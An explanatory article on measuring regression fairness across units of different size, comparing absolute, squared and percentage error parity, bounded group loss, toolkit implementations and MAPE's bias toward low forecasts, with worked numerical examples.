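# Comparing prediction errors fairly across units of different size: absolute, percentage and variance-based measures

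## What is being compared: units, groups and kinds of error

Regression, in statistics and machine learning, is the prediction of a number, such as the sale price of a house, the rides that people in a city zone will request tonight, or a patient's medical costs next year. Classification instead predicts a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". The numbers a regression model predicts can differ enormously in size. A city centre may produce thousands of ride requests on an evening when an outlying zone produces four. An error of ten rides hardly matters in the centre but is more than twice the outlying zone's entire demand. Whether the model serves both places equally well therefore depends on how one measures its errors.

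An auditor can ask for equal errors in the original measure (such as dollars or rides), equal percentage errors, or an even spread of errors across everything the model predicts. The same predictor can pass one of these tests and fail another.

A *unit* is the thing whose value the model predicts, such as a house, a city zone or a patient. Low-value units have small true values on the scale in question, and high-value units have large ones. When a model predicts medical costs, for example, a very sick patient with large bills is a high-value unit. A *group* is a set of units to be compared with another set, such as the zones where most residents are Black and the zones where most are white. Comparing groups is different from comparing units of different size, but the two can be hard to separate. If one group's houses are mostly cheap, any difference in how a model handles cheap and expensive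 houses will also appear as a difference between groups.

### Four kinds of error

Write *y* for the true value and *ŷ* for the prediction. Then:

- signed error = *ŷ* − *y*, positive for an over-prediction and negative for an under-prediction;
- absolute error = |*ŷ* − *y*|, the size of the miss without its direction;
- squared error = (*ŷ* − *y*)², which makes large misses count for much more than small ones;
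- percentage error = (*ŷ* − *y*) / *y*, the miss as a share of the true value, with or without its sign.

A forecast of 10 for a true value of 8 has a signed error of 2, an absolute error of 2, a squared error of 4 and a percentage error of 25%. Some fields subtract the forecast from the true value instead, so over-predictions are negative. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, recommends checking which convention is in use before discussing errors.

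Each kind of error can be averaged. The mean of the signed errors measures bias, the tendency to run high or low overall. The mean absolute error (MAE) measures the typical size of a miss. The mean squared error (MSE) is in awkward units, such as squared dollars, so people often report its square root, the RMSE. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the percentage errors after dropping their signs.

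Only the percentage version does not depend on the scale of the data. *Error measures* gives the example of a forecaster who reports an MAE of 15. That is excellent if average demand is about 2,000, but if it is 30, the forecasts are typically off by half the average demand. MAPE removes this ambiguity, but it favours forecasts that run low.

### Why tests for yes/no decisions do not carry over

Most of the literature on algorithmic fairness developed around classification. *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the user guide for the fairness-testing software library Fairlearn, describes the standard tests. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same proportion of each group. Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true-positive rates (how often the model predicts yes when the answer is yes) and equal false-positive rates (how often it predicts yes when the answer is no).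 Equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates.

All of these compare rates, which are calculated by counting errors. A yes/no prediction can be wrong in only two ways, and every wrong "yes" counts the same. Nearly every house price prediction is wrong by some amount, so before counting failures, somebody has to decide how big a miss counts as a failure, whether too high is as bad as too low, and whether to measure the miss in dollars or percent.

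Equalized odds is also hard to apply to house prices in practice. It compares people who share the same true outcome, which is easy with two possible outcomes. But hardly any two houses have exactly the same true price, so there is too little data for a direct comparison. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, attribute this difficulty to the need to estimate conditional densities, for example how likely a system is to overcharge by a particular amount, and offer approximations.

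Approximations can disagree, however. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, scored the predictions of 22 models on three datasets (law students' grades, community crime rates and insurance costs) with several estimators of the same fairness criterion. For the regression form of demographic parity, which model looked fairest depended heavily on the estimator. The scores from two of the estimators had rank correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

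When a yes/no outcome is more common in one group than in another, a well-known theorem shows that no imperfect score can achieve both calibration within groups (among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group) and balance (among people with the same outcome, average scores are equal in every group). Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that an imperfect regression model can achieve both, so the theorem does not fully carry over to numerical outcomes. In their example, true values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the model knows only whether a value exceeds one half. It predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, with membership random inside each half. The model is balanced because people with the same true value always receive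 the same prediction, and it is calibrated because people with the same prediction have the same average true value in every group.

The impossibility holds again for models that are calibrated overall if one group's share only rises, or only falls, as the true value increases, and the average prediction never changes faster than the true value does. The example doesn't meet the second condition because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway mark.

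Elzayn and Goldin also find that accuracy is less simply related to fairness when the outcome is a number. For yes/no outcomes and a model that is calibrated overall, a lower mean squared error always reduces the net total of miscalibration and imbalance. For numeric outcomes, that total depends on where along the scale the systematic errors fall and on which group clusters there, so a more accurate model can have a larger total. A fairness test for regression, unlike a yes/no test, therefore has to account for the size of the units.

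### Error parity and the choice it leaves open

*FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not settled on a universal metric for group fairness in regression, and lists four criteria in use. The first two compare predictions rather than errors. One tests whether each group receives the same distribution of predictions, and the other tests whether predictions match across groups when units above and below some threshold are considered separately. The third divides the predictions into bins and applies equalized odds to the bins, and the fourth is error parity.

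Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, define error parity as the requirement that prediction errors have the same distribution in every group, so that the error *r* is statistically independent of group membership *s* (*r* ⊥ *s*). This is stricter than requiring equal average errors. They test for it with the Anderson–Darling test, which assesses whether several samples could have come from one distribution. If the test finds a difference, they shuffle the group labels many times to see whether the gaps in mean, variance, skewness (a longer tail on one side) and kurtosis (the weight of extreme errors) are larger than chance would produce.

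The definition does not fix what *r* is. Gursoy and Kakadiaris list the candidates:

- signed differences, when both the amount and the direction of a miss matter;
- absolute differences, when direction does not matter, which they expect to be rare in practice;
- squared differences, with or without the sign, when large misses deserve a heavier penalty;
- percentage differences, when a miss matters in proportion to the true value;
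- a variant that divides by a combination of prediction and true value, for data where the true value may be tiny or zero.

They prescribe none of these. Where more than one is plausible, they advise running the analysis with each and reporting every result.

When comparing whole distributions of errors, the choices that matter are whether to keep the sign and whether to divide by the size of the unit. If two groups have the same distribution of signed errors, they also have the same distributions of absolute and squared errors, since both are calculated from the signed error alone. The reverse is not true. For example, a group that the model always over-predicts by 10 and a group that it always under-predicts by 10 have identical absolute errors but different signed errors. Percentage errors also depend on the true value, so two groups with identical errors in dollars will generally have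 different percentage errors if their houses differ in price.

Squaring errors makes a difference when one compares only their averages, as much published work does. Hu and colleagues define error parity as equal expected absolute error, the option that Gursoy and Kakadiaris thought would rarely suit a real problem. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses the gap between groups in mean squared error. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) uses the gap in mean signed error for continuous outcomes. *DemOpts* (2024), on forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties, uses the term "error parity" for a comparison of average normalised error across racial and ethnic groups. All four are reasonable readings of "equal errors", but they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

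### Three units and three predictors

In a small example, three units have true values of 4, 100 and 2,500. Predictor A over-predicts each by 10, predictor B by 10% of its true value, and predictor C by the square root of its true value. C's errors therefore grow with size, but more slowly than size itself.

| True value | A: absolute | A: percentage | B: absolute | B: percentage | C: absolute | C: percentage |
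|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 250% | 0.4 | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% | 250 | 10% | 50 | 2% |
| Average | 10 | 86.8% | 86.8 | 10% | 20.7 | 20.7% |

The predictors agree on the middle unit, where each is off by 10, or 10%, and differ only on the smallest and largest units. Predictor A predicts 14 for the unit worth 4, which is useless for most purposes, and 2,510 for the unit worth 2,500, which is very accurate. Predictor B predicts 4.4 and 2,750. The averages in the bottom row mirror each other because each true value is 25 times the one before it.

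A has the lowest MAE and B the highest. The order reverses for MAPE, and C is second on both measures. C's errors differ between units in both absolute and percentage terms. They are equal only when each is divided by the square root of the unit's true value, which gives 1 for every unit.

Holistic AI's *Regression*, the documentation of a fairness toolkit, lists the ratio of the groups' MAEs among its measures of equal opportunity, with 1 as the ideal. It also lists a ratio of RMSEs and a difference in correlations, but no measure based on percentage error. If the unit worth 4 and the unit worth 2,500 are two groups with one member each, predictor A scores 1 on the MAE ratio. With the high-value unit's error as the numerator, B scores 625 and C scores 25, and both scores would count as bias against the high-value unit. If the toolkit used percentage errors instead, B would score 1, and A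 would show a 625-fold disadvantage for the low-value unit. An analyst who uses only the toolkit's measures has therefore chosen an error function, perhaps without noticing.

### Size, direction and spread

All the predictions in the table are too high, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In practice, some predictions are too high and others too low, and a single measure of error then tends to mix three separate properties of the errors: their size, their direction, and how evenly they are spread across units.

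A biased forecast can have smaller errors than an unbiased one. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is always off by 1, so its MAE is 1, but its errors cancel and its mean signed error is 0. A second forecast alternates with demand but is always 0.5 too low, so its mean signed error is −0.5 and its MAE is 0.5. Because errors can cancel, comparing groups by mean signed error alone can also mislead. A group whose members are off by +50 and −50 gets the same score as a group with perfect predictions.

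The direction of error can also depend on the size of the unit, and an overall average hides this. Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, split the MAE into a part due to overall bias, a part due to errors that change steadily with the true value, and the remaining scatter. They applied this to a reconstruction of the Colorado River's yearly flow from tree rings. The average flow was 18.53 billion cubic metres and the MAE was 2.12 billion. Overall bias contributed only 0.08 billion of the MAE, but 34% came from errors that varied with the flow. The model underestimated high-flow years and, to a lesser extent, overestimated low-flow years. Tests of property tax assessments check for the same pattern, because an owner whose cheap house is valued too high pays too much tax.

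The RMSE depends on how much the misses vary as well as how large they are on average, which is one reason Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, object to it as a measure of average error. Two misses of 10 give an MAE and an RMSE of 10, while misses of 0 and 20 give the same MAE but an RMSE of about 14. In the table, A has an MAE and an RMSE of 10, while B has an MAE of 86.8 and an RMSE of about 144, because nearly all of B's error comes from one unit. Someone who sees only B's RMSE cannot tell how much of it comes from large errors and how much from uneven ones.

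Measuring spread also requires choosing between signed and absolute errors. The constant forecast of 11 has signed errors of +1 and −1, but its absolute errors are always 1 and so have no spread.

The effect of an uneven spread on people depends on how the predictions are used. Gursoy and Kakadiaris give the example of a model that sets credit limits. Suppose men and women have the same average signed error, but men's errors vary more. Neither sex is favored over the other on average, but women are treated more consistently, while some men get limits that are too high and others get limits that are too low.

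In their test of COVID-19 forecasts for US counties, the group whose forecasts were too low by more on average was not the group whose errors varied more. They used percentage error because county populations differ so much, and compared counties where the non-Hispanic white share of the population was above the national figure with all other counties. The forecast that combined several models understated the epidemic more in the whiter counties, with a mean signed error of −10%, compared with −6% in the others. Its errors varied more in the other counties, with a standard deviation of 36%, compared with 33% in the whiter counties. For one of the individual models, from Johns Hopkins University, the standard deviations were 112% in the other counties and 59% in the whiter ones.

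## Equal absolute errors

A predictor satisfies parity of absolute error between units if |*ŷ* − *y*|, in the original measure, is the same for every unit. Predictor A in the example above, which is always 10 too high, does this. Real models hardly ever meet this condition, so an auditor needs a score for how close a model comes. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._regression* includes the Jain index, which dates from 1984 and originally measured how evenly a shared computer system divides its resources. The index is the square of the summed absolute errors, divided by the number of units times the sum of the squared errors. It equals 1 when all the absolute errors match. Predictor A scores 1, C scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36. The index should be used with caution, according to the code's notes, because nobody proposed it as a fairness measure for machine learning.

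Between two groups *a* and *b*, parity means equal average errors, and there are two common ways to express a departure from it:

- as a difference, MAE*ₐ* − MAE*ᵦ*, which is ideally 0;
- as a ratio, MAE*ₐ* / MAE*ᵦ*, which is ideally 1.

Equal absolute errors can be required of individual units or of group averages, and either requirement can use the RMSE instead of the MAE. If all units have equal absolute errors, all groups have equal average errors, no matter how the units are grouped. But groups can have equal averages even when the errors of their units differ. The MAE and RMSE versions can also disagree, because when two groups have the same MAE, the group whose errors vary more in size has the higher RMSE.

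### Dollars, cents and the size of a gap

Suppose a model's MAE is $20,000 in one group and $25,000 in another. The difference is $5,000 and the ratio of the larger to the smaller is 1.25. In cents, the difference becomes 500,000 but the ratio is still 1.25, because multiplying every price by a constant multiplies every error by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio. The same is true of RMSE. A difference in mean squared error grows by a factor of 10,000 when dollars become cents.

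Therefore, no single limit on the difference can suit every dataset. The ratio avoids this problem but doesn't show how large the difference is, since MAEs of $20 and $25 also give 1.25. Although the ratio has no units, it still compares absolute errors rather than percentage errors, so a $10,000 miss on a cheap house counts the same as a $10,000 miss on an expensive one.

In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two methods why they had chosen it, and all five had chosen the difference only because earlier papers had. In their example, one group has a false-positive rate of 0.02 and the other 0.01. The first group gets false alarms at twice the rate of the second, even though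 the difference of 0.01 looks harmless.

Part of their case applies only to yes/no decisions. They measure unfairness on the ratio scale as 1 minus the smaller value divided by the larger, which equals the difference divided by the larger value. Rates never exceed 1, so this division never makes the number smaller, and any limit on the ratio measure also limits the difference. MAEs in dollars can be far above 1. For MAEs of $20,000 and $25,000, the ratio measure is 0.2 and the difference is 5,000. A limit of 0.2 on the ratio measure still keeps the difference within 20% of the larger MAE, but the allowed gap grows as the model gets worse, from $200 when the worse group's MAE is $1,000 to $20,000 when it is $100,000.

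### Capping each group's error

Equality is not the only possible aim. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define *bounded group loss*, which requires each group's average loss to stay at or below a chosen cap ζ:

E[ℓ(*Y*, *f*(*X*)) | *A* = *a*] ≤ ζ for every group *a*

Here ℓ is the loss, such as absolute or squared error, *f*(*X*) is the prediction, and *A* is group membership. The model minimises overall loss subject to the cap, which can differ between groups. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the worst-off group's loss while keeping overall loss low, an approach known as max-min fairness.

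Agarwal and colleagues do not require equal errors because some groups are harder to predict than others. If the hardest group's error cannot be reduced, the only way to equalise errors is to make predictions worse for everyone else, which is known as levelling down. A cap on each group's error creates no pressure to do this. The cap may be impossible to meet, but they regard that as useful information because it shows a need for more data on the group or more informative features.

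Their training procedure alternates between adjusting a weight for each group, giving more weight to groups over the cap, and refitting the model to the reweighted data. It produces a random mixture of the fitted models and checks whether that mixture meets the caps. The paper proves that this works up to a small statistical error, but its experiments test only statistical parity, which compares predictions rather than errors.

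*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) lists the same kind of cap as "expectation equivalence within a tolerance". The name is a little misleading, because groups can meet a cap without having nearly equal errors. With a cap of $25,000, one group's MAE could be $1,000 and another's $25,000. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a reasonably small cap makes the groups' losses very similar. The difference between the losses can't exceed the cap, but their ratio can be any size, however small the cap is.

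### Penalising only the groups that lag behind

FairMT, Hu and colleagues' method for training one model on several tasks at once, also aims to avoid levelling down. For regression tasks, it takes the lowest group error (MAE or MSE) as a reference, subtracts it from every group's error, and squares the largest difference. Unlike a cap, the reference comes from the model's own performance, so nobody has to decide in advance what error is acceptable.

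The table compares the two approaches for three imaginary models, with group MAEs in thousands of dollars and a cap of 25.

| Model | Group *a* | Group *b* | Cap of 25 | FairMT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | met | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | met | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | broken | 0 |

Model 3 is the worst for both groups, yet its penalty is zero. Model 2 is model 1 after levelling down, which leaves group *a* worse off and group *b* no better off but reduces the penalty to zero. Because the reference is always the best group, the penalty is the squared gap between the worst group and the best. As a score for a finished model, it is no more one-sided than an ordinary difference.

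Only the training procedure can make the penalty one-sided. If each update treats the best group's error as a fixed target, the penalty acts only to lower the worst group's error. If the target changes with the model, making predictions for the best group worse also lowers the penalty, and only the accuracy part of the training objective discourages this.

Hu and colleagues' results are encouraging but do not directly show smaller gaps in error. On a task of rating how toxic online comments are, their measure of how far the distributions of predictions differ between racial groups was 23.9% for FairMT and 42.7% for a standard multi-task method with no fairness term. Agreement with the true ratings was almost identical (69.3% against 69.2%). However, their fairness scores for regression tasks are calculated from predictions, or from rates after sorting predictions into bins, and not from the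 group MAEs that the penalty acts on.

### The case for counting every dollar equally

All of these methods require a reason to measure error in units such as dollars or rides. The natural argument has three premises: people bear the harm of a bad prediction in those units, a unit of error does the same harm wherever it occurs, and harms add up, so two errors of $5,000 are as bad as one of $10,000. If all three are true, total absolute error is proportional to total harm, and groups with equal MAEs suffer equal harm on average.

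Valuing a home $10,000 too high can cost people the same amount whether the home is worth $50,000 or $1 million. A buyer who trusts the valuation may overpay by $10,000 in either case, and under a 1% property tax either owner pays an extra $100 a year.

It is much less clear that losing those dollars hurts everyone equally. Suppose each buyer's entire wealth equals the value of the home, and losing a given fraction of one's wealth always hurts equally (economists call this logarithmic utility). Losing $10,000 then hurts the buyer of the cheap home about 22 times as much as the buyer of the expensive one. But a bank that owns both homes loses $10,000 either way. It is therefore reasonable to treat each dollar of error as equally harmful for a lender or investor with many properties, but not for households whose wealth is mostly their home.

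Adding up harms also suits the bank better than the household, partly because lending rules have thresholds. Suppose the valuations are $10,000 too low instead, each buyer wants to borrow 80% of the home's true value, and the lender refuses any loan above 85% of the valuation. The lender refuses the loan on the cheap home, which is now 100% of its valuation, but approves the loan on the expensive home, which is 80.8%. With an error of only $5,000, the first loan would be 88.9% of the valuation and the lender would still refuse it, so halving the error would not halve the harm.

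The argument for treating equal absolute errors equally looks stronger for emergency services. If a quiet district with 2 calls in a night and a busy district with 50 each leave one call unanswered, one patient in each district gets no ambulance. It would be strange to give the busy district's patient one twenty-fifth of the weight of the other, as a percentage measure would.

But ambulances may still reach a call that the forecast missed. A busy district has several crews, and one of them can often take an unexpected call. A quiet district may have only one crew, so a second caller has to wait for help from elsewhere. The same forecast error then does more harm in the quiet district, although the reverse could be true if the busy district's crews are already fully occupied. Harm may also grow faster than the size of the error. The first unexpected call may do little harm because the last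 spare crew can take it, while the second has to wait because no crew is left. Squared error would fit that pattern better than absolute error because it penalises large misses more heavily.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only keeping total absolute error small. Making absolute error equal across units requires a further assumption about who is owed equal treatment. One unanswered call in each district is fair if districts are owed equal treatment, but not if callers are, because a caller had a one-in-two chance of getting no ambulance in the quiet district and a one-in-fifty chance in the busy one. The difference between treating units equally and treating people equally is easy to overlook with house prices, where a unit usually corresponds to one household.

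### What an overall MAE hides

People who build or choose models by MAE can also have little reason to improve predictions for small units. Predictor B's absolute errors are 0.4, 10 and 250, so the largest unit contributes 96% of the total of 260.4. Halving the error on that unit would cut the MAE from 86.8 to 45.1, while eliminating the error on the smallest unit would cut it only to 86.7.

Choosing between models by MAE can therefore favour one that predicts small units much worse and large units only slightly better. Suppose a revised version of B predicts 14 for the unit worth 4, an error of 10, but reduces the error on the largest unit from 250 to 240. The total error falls from 260.4 to 260, so MAE favours the revised version, even though its forecast for the smallest unit is three and a half times the true value. The imbalance is greater with squared errors, where the largest unit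 accounts for 99.8% of B's total squared error.

This happens because B's errors grow with the size of the unit. Predictor A's errors do not, and each unit contributes exactly a third of A's total error. The problem also requires a trade-off between units. A model flexible enough to fit every unit separately could improve on the small ones without doing worse on the large ones. But most models share parameters across units, and when errors grow with size, training on MAE will mostly favour the high-value units in these trade-offs.

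An overall MAE can hide large errors in a small group in the same way. If 90% of homes belong to a group with an MAE of $20,000 and 10% to a group with an MAE of $60,000, the overall MAE is $24,000. Reporting MAE by group reveals the gap, but the most expensive homes can still dominate the average within each group.

### What fairness toolkits implement

Most toolkits that offer these measures let the user decide how large a gap is acceptable. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* describes a tool that calculates any metric by group and reports the worst group's result. It also reports the difference and ratio between the highest and lowest groups, or between each group and the overall value. The tool sets no passing threshold for any of these results. For training, Fairlearn's only regression constraint is bounded group loss, which caps each group's absolute or squared error. The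 cap has no default value.

Users of the constraint also set a range of values, and Fairlearn clips anything outside it before calculating the loss. In Fairlearn's example, a prediction of 1.3 for a true value of 0.9 has an absolute error of 0.4 when the range extends to 2, but only 0.1 when it stops at 1. If the upper limit for house prices were $1 million, a prediction of $2.5 million for a $1.5 million home would have an error of zero, because both values would be clipped to $1 million. A careless choice of range can remove the errors on high-value units from the fairness test.

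The business-software company SAP also uses bounded group loss and requires the user to supply the cap (*FairMLRegression*). The default loss is mean squared error, so the cap is in squared units. To keep every group's RMSE at or below $20,000, a user would have to enter 400 million, or 4 trillion if the prices were in cents. Dataiku's *Evaluating group fairness* limits its own measures to classification. For regression, it suggests bounded group loss or comparing performance across subgroups.

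Holistic AI's toolkit sets no acceptable range around the ideal value of 1 for its MAE and RMSE ratios. By default it calculates each ratio twice, once for everyone and once for the top 20% of predictions. It has no matching check on the lowest predictions, where a given dollar error is largest relative to the value.

Users should also check which group's error is the numerator. Holistic AI's documentation divides group *b*'s error by group *a*'s, while the source code divides *a*'s by *b*'s, yet both describe a low ratio as bias against group *a*. If group *a* has an MAE of 10 and group *b* an MAE of 20, the code returns 0.5, which its description would classify as bias against group *a* even though group *a* has the smaller errors.

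KenSci's *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis* counts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair by default. Its examples are ratios for yes/no decisions, and it gives the range for a difference in MAE only as "Problem Specific". But it also lists an MAE ratio, and a reader could easily apply the 0.8–1.2 range to it.

There is little to justify doing so. The figure of 0.8 matches the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Fairlearn argues that the rule has no validity outside that legal setting, and that even within it a breach is only initial evidence of discrimination. The rule covers selection rates, so it gives no guidance on how much larger one group's valuation errors may be than another's. The range is also asymmetrical. A model fails if one group's MAE is 1.22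 times the other's, but the same model passes if the analyst swaps the groups, because the ratio becomes 0.82.

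## Equal percentage errors

A predictor satisfies parity of percentage error between units if |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* is the same for every unit. Predictor B, which is always 10% too high, does this. Percentage errors come from the prediction-to-actual ratio, *ŷ* / *y*. Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives the signed percentage error, so a ratio of 1.1 is an error of +10% and a ratio of 0.9 is an error of −10%. For a group of units, an auditor can report:

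- the mean ratio, which is the average of *ŷ* / *y* and ideally 1;
- the mean percentage error (MPE), which is the average of (*ŷ* − *y*) / *y*, or the mean ratio minus 1, and ideally 0;
- the MAPE, which is the average of |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* and ideally 0.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the MPE, as signed errors in dollars do, but not in the MAPE.

None of these figures changes when dollars are converted to cents, so a five-point gap between two groups' MAPEs means the same in any currency. But dividing by the true value makes sense only on a scale with a real zero. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, gives temperature as a counterexample. A forecast of 11°C on a day that reaches 10°C is 10% too high, but in Fahrenheit the same forecast is 51.8° against 50°, an error of 3.6%.

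Businesses have used percentage errors widely for decades. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects four surveys of forecasting in businesses and other organisations. The share of respondents using absolute percentage error was 9% in a survey published in 1982, 52% in one from 1995, and about 45% in two from 2006 and 2007.

### The case for counting every percent equally

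The argument for percentage error assumes that the harm from a loss is proportional to the loss as a share of what the unit has, and that units of every size deserve equal weight. If both assumptions hold, total harm is proportional to MAPE, and groups with equal MAPEs suffer equal harm on average.

Property tax fits the first premise well. Under a 1% tax, valuing a home 10% too high adds $50 to the bill for a $50,000 home and $1,000 to the bill for a $1 million home. Both owners overpay their tax by 10%, which is 0.1% of their home's value.

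The premise fits less well when the predicted quantity is not something the unit owns. For example, a patient with $100,000 in medical bills is not 20 times as rich as one with $5,000. If the payments a health plan receives fall 10% short of costs for both patients, the plan loses $10,000 on the sicker patient and $500 on the other, so it has far more reason to avoid the sicker one.

The argument also depends on the cost of an error growing with the size of the unit, but some costs are fixed. For example, an owner might have to pay a surveyor $500 to contest an excessive valuation. The fee is the same whether the valuation is 10% or 20% too high, so doubling the percentage error does not double the cost. The fee is also 1% of the value of a $50,000 home but only 0.05% of the value of a $1 million home. If losses matter in proportion to wealth, the same 10% error therefore does 20 times as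 much harm to the owner of the cheaper home.

As with emergency calls, a percentage measure of ride forecasts gives too little weight to each person in a busy area. If forecasts fall 25% short in a zone with 4 requests and in a zone with 2,500, one passenger misses out in the small zone and 625 in the large one, but MAPE counts both errors equally. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, raise a similar objection about stock control, where losses depend on the dollars tied up in extra inventory or lost in missed sales.

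The second premise, that every unit should have equal weight, is easier to defend for products than for zones with very different numbers of passengers. *Error measures* points out that a slow-selling product may matter as much as a fast-selling one, or more. In a pharmacy, a slow-selling drug may be the only treatment for a rare disease.

Equal weight can also make comparisons between models more reliable. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-analysis of the M-Competition, a large forecasting contest, in which five of the 1,001 data series dominated the RMSE rankings. When they ranked between 11 and 13 forecasting methods on separate samples of economic data, the average rank correlation between samples was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE. They did not test the MAE, so some of that difference may come from squaring the errors rather than from the size of the series.

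### Why MAPE favours low predictions

A sensible prediction of house prices or ride demand is never negative, so a prediction that is too low can be off by at most 100%. Predictions that are too high have no such limit. If the true value is 1, a forecast of 5 is off by 400%.

For a fixed true value, percentage error counts misses of the same amount equally. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 are both off by 10%. But the error is larger for an overprediction than for an underprediction by the same factor. Predicting half the true value is an error of 50%, while predicting double is an error of 100%. For a third and triple, the errors are 67% and 200%.

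This affects comparisons between groups. If a model values every home in one neighbourhood at half its price and every home in another at double, the MAPEs are 50% and 100%, and the second neighbourhood's predictions appear twice as bad. For the second neighbourhood's MAPE to fall to 50%, the model would have to overvalue homes there by no more than half.

The asymmetry also changes which forecast is best when the outcome is uncertain. A forecaster then has to sum up a range of possible outcomes in one number, and the best number depends on the error measure, as Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, argues. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. For MAPE, the expected error of a forecast *x* for an uncertain outcome *Y* is

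E[|*x* − *Y*| / *Y*] = E[(1/*Y*) × |*x* − *Y*|]

The expected absolute percentage error is an expected absolute error in which each outcome *Y* is weighted by 1/*Y*. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it, so the expected error is lowest where the outcomes on each side have the same total weight. That point is the weighted median, which Gneiting calls the (−1)-median. It is at or below the ordinary median because low outcomes have the largest weights.

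The same weighting applies when training a model. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) show in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that finding the best model under MAPE is equivalent to minimising a weighted MAE. MAPE is common in influenza forecasting too, although *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes the quantity that MAPE targets as "nonstandard and rather exotic".

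### Forecasting a die

For example, the outcomes 1 to 6 of a fair die are equally likely, so their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The outcome 1 has less than half of that total, but 1 and 2 together have 1.5, which is more than half. The weighted median is therefore 2, although the average roll is 3.5.

| Forecast for every roll | Mean signed error | MAE | MPE | MAPE |
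|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −59% | 59% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.83 | −18% | 52% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +23% | 61% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +43% | 71% |
| 4 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +63% | 81% |

Even a forecast of 1, which is too low five times out of six, has a lower MAPE than a forecast of 3.5. The software company SAS describes a version of this experiment by Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin. SAS warns that forecasters whose only goal is a low MAPE will deliberately forecast too low, which could leave a business chronically short of stock.

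The MPE misleads in the opposite way. A forecast of 3.5 is right on average, yet its MPE is +43%, because rolls below 3.5 produce much larger percentage errors than rolls above it. The MPE is zero when the forecast is about 2.45, the harmonic mean of the six outcomes. A positive MPE is therefore weak evidence that a model over-predicts.

Changing the denominator does not remove the problem. Dividing by the prediction favors high forecasts instead of low ones, because the best forecast is then the median after weighting each outcome by its own value. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives this result alongside the one for MAPE. For the die, the best forecast is 5. The symmetric MAPE divides by the average of the prediction and the true value, but Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, advises against using it at all.

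### Noisier units get lower forecasts

Some houses, patients and zones are much harder to predict than others. The lognormal distribution, a common approximation for prices and costs with a long tail of high values, can illustrate the difference. The logarithm of a lognormal outcome follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. About two-thirds of outcomes are within a factor of 1.2 of the median when *s* is 0.2, and within a factor of 2.2 when *s* is 0.8.

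The mean of the distribution is exp(*μ* + *s*²/2) and the median is exp(*μ*). Weighting every outcome by 1 divided by its value gives another lognormal distribution with the same *s*, but the centre of the logarithms moves from *μ* to *μ* − *s*². The median of this new distribution, exp(*μ* − *s*²), is the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE. As a share of the mean, it is

exp(*μ* − *s*²) / exp(*μ* + *s*²/2) = exp(−1.5 *s*²)

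The table gives the best forecast under each measure when the mean is 100.

| Aim | Forecast when *s* = 0.2 | Forecast when *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error (mean) | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest expected absolute error (median) | 98 | 73 |
| Expected MPE of zero (harmonic mean) | 96 | 53 |
| Lowest expected MAPE ((−1)-median) | 94 | 38 |

With little noise, forecasting low reduces the expected MAPE only slightly. Lowering the forecast from 100 to 94 reduces it from 16.6% to 15.9%. With more noise (*s* = 0.8), lowering the forecast from 100 to 38 halves the expected MAPE, from 115% to 58%.

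Suppose demand averages 1,000 rides in a central zone with *s* = 0.2 and 10 rides in an outlying zone with *s* = 0.8. A model flexible enough to minimise expected MAPE in each zone would predict about 942 rides for the central zone and 3.8 for the outlying zone. A dispatcher who followed these predictions would send enough drivers for 94% of average demand in the central zone but only 38% in the outlying zone. A company that chose MAPE to make small zones count as much as large ones would therefore give the small zones worse service.

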